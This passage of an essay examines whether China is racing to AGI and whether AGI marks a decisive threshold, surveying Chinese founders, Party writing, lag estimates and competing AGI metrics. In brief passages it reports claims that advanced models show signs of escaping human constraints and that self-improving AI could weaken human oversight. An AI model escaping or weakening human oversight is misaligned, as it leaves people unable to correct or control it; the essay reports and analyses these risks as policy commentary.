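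Jamestown also counts as evidence the AI Plus initiative, which doesn't mention AGI, and a ministry meeting about putting "general large models" into factories, which sounds like general-purpose AI rather than AGI. It has good evidence that Chinese governments fund AGI research, but much weaker evidence that national strategy centers on AGI.

### Companies that want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the most committed believer in AGI among China's company heads. He spoke to investors for four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes a Chinese newspaper's report that one of the investors had. According to the summary by 凤凰网财经, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang told investors that DeepSeek has one main goal, AGI, and has given up products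 such as video generation to improve its chances. He expects AI to learn continuously on the job, then develop its own next version, and finally work in robots, a progression he calls a "gradual singularity".

Liang also believes in scaling, so he accepts much of the threshold view. But he plans to let anyone download DeepSeek's best models, and he told the investors that history would abandon anybody who tried to keep the gains from AI to themselves. He probably wouldn't share his best models if he expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance.

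Other founders have similar ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), regards self-improving AI as a critical pathway to AGI and has warned that it could make human oversight harder. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception.

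Chinese AI companies have far less money to spend on AGI than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, by Graylin's figures. These sums aren't directly comparable, since the infrastructure spending covers every use of AI. Computing power is a closer comparison. Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 high-end chips and was trying to catch up with the Americans using a twentieth of their computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

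In China, who talks about AGI is a poor guide to who is working on it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American companies would call these results the beginning of self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term.

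### A mind with a body

Zhu Songchun, who runs Beijing's institute for general AI, doubts that enlarging language models will lead to AGI. He thinks a general intelligence must be embodied, meaning that it acts in the physical world and learns from what happens. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, also considers embodiment crucial, though he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes a progression in which AI learns first by talking with people, then by acting in virtual worlds, and finally in the real one.

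Their main argument is that text contains only what people have already written down. A robot that drops a cup learns something new about cups, grip and its own hands. Wu has similarly argued, when discussing Alibaba's plans, that AI cannot keep improving itself on a fixed stock of data.

If they are right, an explosion of progress inside one company's data centre is less likely. Software can run a test thousands of times a second, but a robot has to wait for the cup to fall. Progress would also depend on having many robots at work, which would favour China. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than all other countries combined. Qian suspects that the theory became popular partly because it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. She thinks the American faith in software is convenient in the same way, because the United States has the chips.

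Liang disagrees. He puts robots at the end of his sequence, after AI has begun to improve itself, and thinks models of the physical world have little to do with how intelligent a system can become. But the embodied view has reached the top of the government. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, regards AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

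Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, draws the important line between AGI and superintelligence. In an interview that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he describes AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something like a living being that people would find hard to understand or control. On his account, a country could welcome AGI and still fear the superintelligence that might follow.

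### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the very front since 2023 has been American, but people disagree about the size of the lead.

| Who made the estimate | When | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Liang | May 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Minval | Autumn 2026 | A few months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat the best American models on a test of finding security flaws in software. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) reports both results. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* writes that before that summer, American researchers had thought they were widening their lead.

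The July ranking was out of date by the autumn, when Anthropic had Opus 5.5. Test scores may also make a follower look closer than it is, because it knows which tests to aim for. A more demanding comparison is with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring. Tang has predicted that China will match it before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects this in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The February date would mean a lag of about ten months.

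How much a ten-month gap matters depends on whether one accepts the argument about dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks such a gap could be decisive. Liang hopes to narrow it to six months or even three, and doesn't talk as though a company that is behind has already lost.

### An "intelligence explosion" in a Party journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. 青原 wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage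 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The author doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Much of the essay is about poor countries' lack of computing power, slow international rule-making, and "individual countries" that restrict exports. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion has now appeared in the Party's main journal, but the author presents it as a danger that no country can handle alone and doesn't suggest that whoever sets it off first would dominate.

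The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in September is weaker evidence that China sees AGI the same way than its American name suggests. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports American officials as saying that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". Trump was by then calling all AI super intelligence, so the American name does not show that either government had Bostrom's idea in mind.

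The two sides did agree to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not see AGI as a decisive threshold in the AI race. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that China's leaders had not made it a national priority, and that there was no sign of an effort like the Manhattan Project.

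The Five-Year Plan and the *Qiushi* essay have since made it harder to argue that Chinese leaders ignore AGI, but neither amounts to a crash programme. Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of its priorities. After Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government required its companies to seek approval to buy it, and by spring 2026 the US commerce secretary was suggesting that none had been sold. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have let its companies buy the best chips they could get, but Beijing seems to care more about ending its dependence on American ones.

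Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he said this view makes him an outlier. He also said the firms see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety and security. That is a sensible plan unless the strong form of the dominance claim is true, in which case a follower could not catch up and the plan would be disastrous.

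China could also change its mind about AGI. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said in December 2025 that he was thankful Beijing did not seem convinced about AGI. He feared that if Beijing became convinced late, it would have to pay more to catch up, and the result could be dangerous. Beijing could act quickly because it can direct private companies when it thinks a critical national interest is at stake. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which would be a first step away from sharing them.

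It is harder to assess whether Beijing is hiding an AGI effort. In another article, also called *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk's writers describe a hypothetical scenario in which the government locks away a powerful model so that outsiders hear only rumours. Qian doubts that the laboratories are deliberately hiding their ambitions. A secret project would also need many chips, and Chinese companies are already short of them.

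On present evidence, China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies are trying to reach AGI, but its government is not organising the country around getting there first. Sheehan thinks Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders judge developments without assuming that story is true. If he is right, a striking enough development could still convince them of it.

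### Could the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race to AGI could start one. If Americans announced that they were racing China for dominance, Chinese leaders would conclude that they had to respond, and their response would confirm American fears. Rendall and colleagues describe the risk as a security dilemma, in which each state's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

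False beliefs about a rival have sped up an arms programme before. In the late 1950s the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, hundreds more than the United States planned to deploy. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and the prediction turned out to be wrong.

Trump's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. According to Sheehan, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China.

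There is also good evidence that people in China have noticed and resent it. On 12 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "certain countries" of restricting technology in the name of national security. The next day Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. His post went viral and most comments were supportive, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

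But they mainly see an attempt to hold China back. ChinaTalk's writer finds that analysts in Beijing struggle to believe Americans are sincere about AGI, and look to company accounts and opinion polls to explain what they do. One Chinese man with a long career around AI was baffled to hear that Amodei's position rested on a belief in democracy and in AGI's power. Chinese leaders who regard the AGI story as a cover for commercial or anti-Chinese motives have less reason to race to AGI, though they still have good reason to want their own chips.

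The evidence for a Chinese response is the thinnest. Graylin argues that export controls accelerated China's efforts to make advanced chips, but that is a reaction to a policy, and China would want the chips whatever it thought about AGI. Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", but he meant that other companies would automate his job even if he stopped working. The most direct testimony comes from one Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, who said the Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

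Some of China's interest in AGI also began too early to be a response to Washington, or began for other reasons. Beijing's institute for general AI dates from 2020, before most American officials talked about AGI, and Liang seems to be following his own convictions. When American researchers' warnings about extinction made headlines in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called for international rules to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). If the government began pooling companies' chips for a single AGI project soon after an American announcement, that would be much stronger evidence that the story was self-fulfilling. Transformer found no concerted move of that kind in 2026.

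## Is there a point at which AGI arrives?

A race to AGI needs some way to tell when someone has reached it. OpenAI and Microsoft never found one that suited their contract. Researchers with no financial stake in the answer have also tried to define the threshold, and their attempts are a good test of whether one exists.

### Levels instead of a line

The Google DeepMind paper *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), compared nine existing definitions of AGI and proposed a scale to accommodate them. Shane Legg was a co-author. The scale rates a system on generality (the range of non-physical tasks it can do) and performance (how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill). An AI's English essays, for example, are compared with those of fluent English writers.

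| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems at this level in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | None |
| Expert | Among the best 10% of skilled adults | None |
| Exceptional | Among the best 1% | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

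Morris and her colleagues thought that many older definitions of AGI, including Legg's, fit the Competent level, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits the Exceptional level. Two companies with very similar machines could therefore honestly announce AGI years apart.

The paper also leaves open how many tasks a system must pass to count as general. Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high but probably less than 100%, since people are not good at everything either. They wanted researchers to focus on "the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint", much as engineers describe self-driving cars by levels of automation. They thought reaching the Competent level might change society quickly, but they associated a military advantage for the first country to arrive with the Superhuman level, three levels higher.

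### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing threshold. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, who disagree on many other questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their method on intelligence testing. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory uses those patterns to sort human thinking into broad abilities. The method adapts ten of these abilities for AI and gives each a weight of 10%. An evaluator gives the AI tasks like those used to test people and adds up the scores, and a total of 100% means AGI.

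| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
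| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

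*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the definition's co-authors, took the result to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI and that mostly ordinary research remained. But a mark in one area may be far harder to gain than a mark in another. GPT-5, for example, already had full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

For a similar reason, Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total and recommend publishing all ten scores. If a system scored 90% but had no long-term memory, people would have to explain their work to it again every day.

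Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no memory. He uses a family of averages that can be made more or less forgiving:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The *s* values are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* determines how far a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores' product. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

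Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the figure in the table. His preferred measure, which averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1, gives 24%. He reports a geometric mean of 16%, but only because he replaces the score of zero for memory with a millionth of full marks. A billionth would have given about 8%, and the true score gives 0%. The same test results can therefore give GPT-5 an AGI score of 58% or 0%, depending on how they are averaged.

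The date AGI arrives also depends on the rule chosen. Suppose that in 2026 an AI scores 100% in mathematics, 60% in vision and 0% in long-term memory. Its vision and memory scores each rise by 10 percentage points a year until they reach 100%, and an evaluator tests it once a year.

| Rule for declaring AGI | Year in which the AI passes |
|---|---|
| The average is at least 60% | 2027 |
| The average is at least 80% | 2030 |
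| The geometric mean is at least 80% | 2032 |
| Every ability is at least 80% | 2034 |
| Every ability is 100% | 2036 |

The machine is the same in every row, yet the dates are up to nine years apart.

The real scores also show how a smooth overall trend can hide an obstacle. Between 2023 and 2025 the total rose by 15 points a year, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in late 2027. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all. With a separate line for each ability, capped at full marks, the total levels off at 77% and AGI never arrives. Two models are far too few for a forecast, and one good idea about memory could overturn the 77% result.

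Researchers also disagree about which abilities to include. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) lists ten faculties, as the 2025 definition does, but its list includes attention and social cognition, and it treats speed separately. If speed were left out of the 2025 definition, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 60%.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing people on the same tasks to show where an AI falls within the human range for each faculty. They describe a hypothetical system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, but do not say that either would be AGI. Most people would not meet even the first standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The real share must be higher, because people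 who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

Under a strict rule, AGI could arrive suddenly if the last missing ability appeared abruptly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. If long-term memory were the last missing ability and somebody solved it, a system that already beat people at everything else could suddenly learn on the job. That would be a real and possibly enormous change, but by then the system's other abilities would be far above the human level, and most would have been affecting the world for years.

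### Has it already happened?

Some people think AGI has already arrived. As Morris and colleagues recount, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 AGI in 2025. In a Nature commentary titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does.

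Erika Johnson, who summarised the commentary for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human 73% of the time, more often than the real people were. The second tier is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that current models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

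They also thought critics held machines to standards they would not apply to people. Models make things up, but people have false memories, and although models have no bodies, Stephen Hawking did physics almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They admitted that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but replied that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as a human being, who is generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator, which isn't.

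Philosophers objected in the comments there. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because a table that listed a good reply to every possible message would converse well without understanding anything. Although this matters a great deal for the nature of minds, it matters very little for a race, since a table of good weapon designs would be just as dangerous as a system that understood them. Daniel Story's more relevant complaint is that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but call it biased towards humans when critics ask for tasks that involve moving about in the world.

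If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI arrived by early 2026, then nobody can name the day it arrived, several companies had it, and none of them came to dominate the others. A defender of the threshold view can answer that Chen and colleagues' standard for AGI is too low. The defender then has to name a decisive point that is more demanding than being about as general as a person.

Legg separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, from more powerful kinds. In November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI arriving before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This forecast is consistent with the papers he co-wrote that treat intelligence as a continuum, because he can predict when AI will reach a given level without believing that anything special happens there. Typical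 people also cannot do AI research, so a system could be minimal AGI and contribute nothing to an intelligence explosion.

Evidence from late 2026 makes it even harder to compare AI with a typical person. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in December, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean. Chen and colleagues had placed early 2026 models in the first two tiers, but results like these arguably belong in the top tier.

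In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google assembled 544 questions that people find easy, building them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, their failure rates probably overstate how often models go wrong in ordinary use. But Burnell and colleagues also note that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task, and a person who leaves an AI to work alone for a day needs it to be right repeatedly.

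Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So even a good single scale of ability can miss a large difference in usefulness. Epoch's standard is higher than most definitions of AGI require, because most well-educated adults would not get a job there.

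An AI system may be able to prove theorems but still misread pictures. Deciding whether it is as intelligent as a person requires weighing these abilities against each other. Legg and Hutter's formula would need weights for the same purpose, and there is still no agreed way to choose them.

### Could anyone act on the news?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, think there is a deeper problem than how to define AGI. Their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb that the Manhattan Project set out to build. Nobody who saw the bomb explode could doubt that it worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, and conclude that if a company announced it tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

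They divide definitions into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- **Effects on the world.** The definition in OpenAI's charter is the best-known example. Kapoor and Narayanan like the emphasis on effects, but nobody can test it in a laboratory. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society would let it run experiments on patients.
- **What happens inside the system.** Some researchers ask whether a machine truly understands or reasons as people do. This is very hard to observe, and AI may transform society without resembling a human mind.
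- **Behaviour in tests.** Scores are easy to collect, but developers can train for the test and produce a system that is much less useful outside it.

All three rest on an argument about adoption. A new technology brings large economic benefits only after firms have built products around it, retrained staff and reorganised work, which took decades for electricity and computers. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the longer Knight First Amendment Institute paper on which the essay draws, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, while accepting that it may be transformative. The paper also distinguishes an AI's capability, which belongs to the system, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control.

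They apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. They expect any lead in inventing AI to be short-lived, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build it, most of them in private companies. They argue that countries would do better to compete at putting it to use.

This is a strong argument against expecting AGI to change the economy overnight, but it is weaker in two cases. A government that wanted AI for sabotage or code-breaking would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. And an AI company that uses its own models for research is both inventor and customer, so it can avoid most of the delays. AI Snake Oil concedes some of this. It expresses doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, but acknowledges that this could be wrong and says governments need early warning of self-improvement. It adds that definitions of AGI don't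 provide this warning, because AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it.

By November 2026 this exception had become a large part of their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research group whose first question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They criticise both those who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still delay new medicines, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

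They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. Mathematics is the clearest example of a field with easily checked answers, since a computer can check a proof. In their tests of open-ended work, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written. If the gap persists, a system could pass every test in a definition of AGI and still be unable to run a research programme.

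### The trouble with AGI as a goal

Pursuing a vaguely defined goal could also distort AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Gubrud and Goertzel meant different things by "AGI", and so do the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI whose definitions are two levels apart on Morris's scale.

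The next trap is bad science. If researchers don't specify what would count against a hypothesis about AGI, almost any result can seem to support it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of researchers who described a model's ability to link objects with their surroundings as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether that ability had much in common with human imagination.

Some of the other traps concern who chooses the goal and why. A definition based on economic value includes a judgement about which activities matter, even though it looks technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example of a measure that leaves such judgements unexamined. Money, fashion or luck may also lead researchers to a goal with little merit, such as the top score on a popular test. A promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a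 system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from handling many kinds of data to coping with tasks a model has never seen. They also object that the pursuit of AGI excludes other disciplines and communities. They would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

A vague goal can still be productive, however. The name Legg suggested for Goertzel's book helped bring together researchers who had been embarrassed to discuss the subject, and the companies that adopted the goal later built systems that can do a remarkably wide range of tasks. The argument by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is also about how researchers should choose their goals, so it leaves open whether AI will cross an important threshold even if the field's goals are confused.

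### Narrower thresholds

The threshold view is easiest to defend if the threshold is something other than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly better successors.

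Thresholds for dangerous abilities have two advantages over AGI as a threshold. Evaluators can test for them, and companies can decide in advance what to do when a model crosses one. Anthropic has tied its safety measures to levels of dangerous ability since 2023. Morris and colleagues noted at the time that its policy set out which abilities go with each level and what precautions the company should take.

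AI might also gain a strategically important ability abruptly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is hard to predict when such jumps will happen, though researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. A government could respond to a jump in hacking ability without deciding whether the model responsible was AGI.

These thresholds give much less support to the idea of a race that one side wins. A company whose model can design a pathogen adds to the danger even if another company already has one that can. A country with a large lead in hacking might be able to do great damage before its rivals caught up, but it would have to act quickly, and its rivals could repair their systems or retaliate.

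AI able to replace AI researchers is a better candidate for a decisive point, because it could make a lead grow. Good's argument and the growth models also depend on this ability, and the AI Futures Project expects it in 2027. Observers can watch for it without settling what general intelligence is, by checking how much faster a company's research is going and how much of the work still requires people.

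Such an AI would not have to be general, so this defence replaces the claim that AGI is the decisive point. It keeps the claims about rapid progress and lasting dominance, which need their own evidence. It may not identify a clear point at which the race is won either. Hendrycks and colleagues' "Recursive AI" has to do all the research without people, so its arrival depends on the last task that still needs them, just as a strict definition of AGI depends on the weakest ability. Research could be going several times faster before then, and a company could gain a decisive lead in that period, before reaching either threshold.
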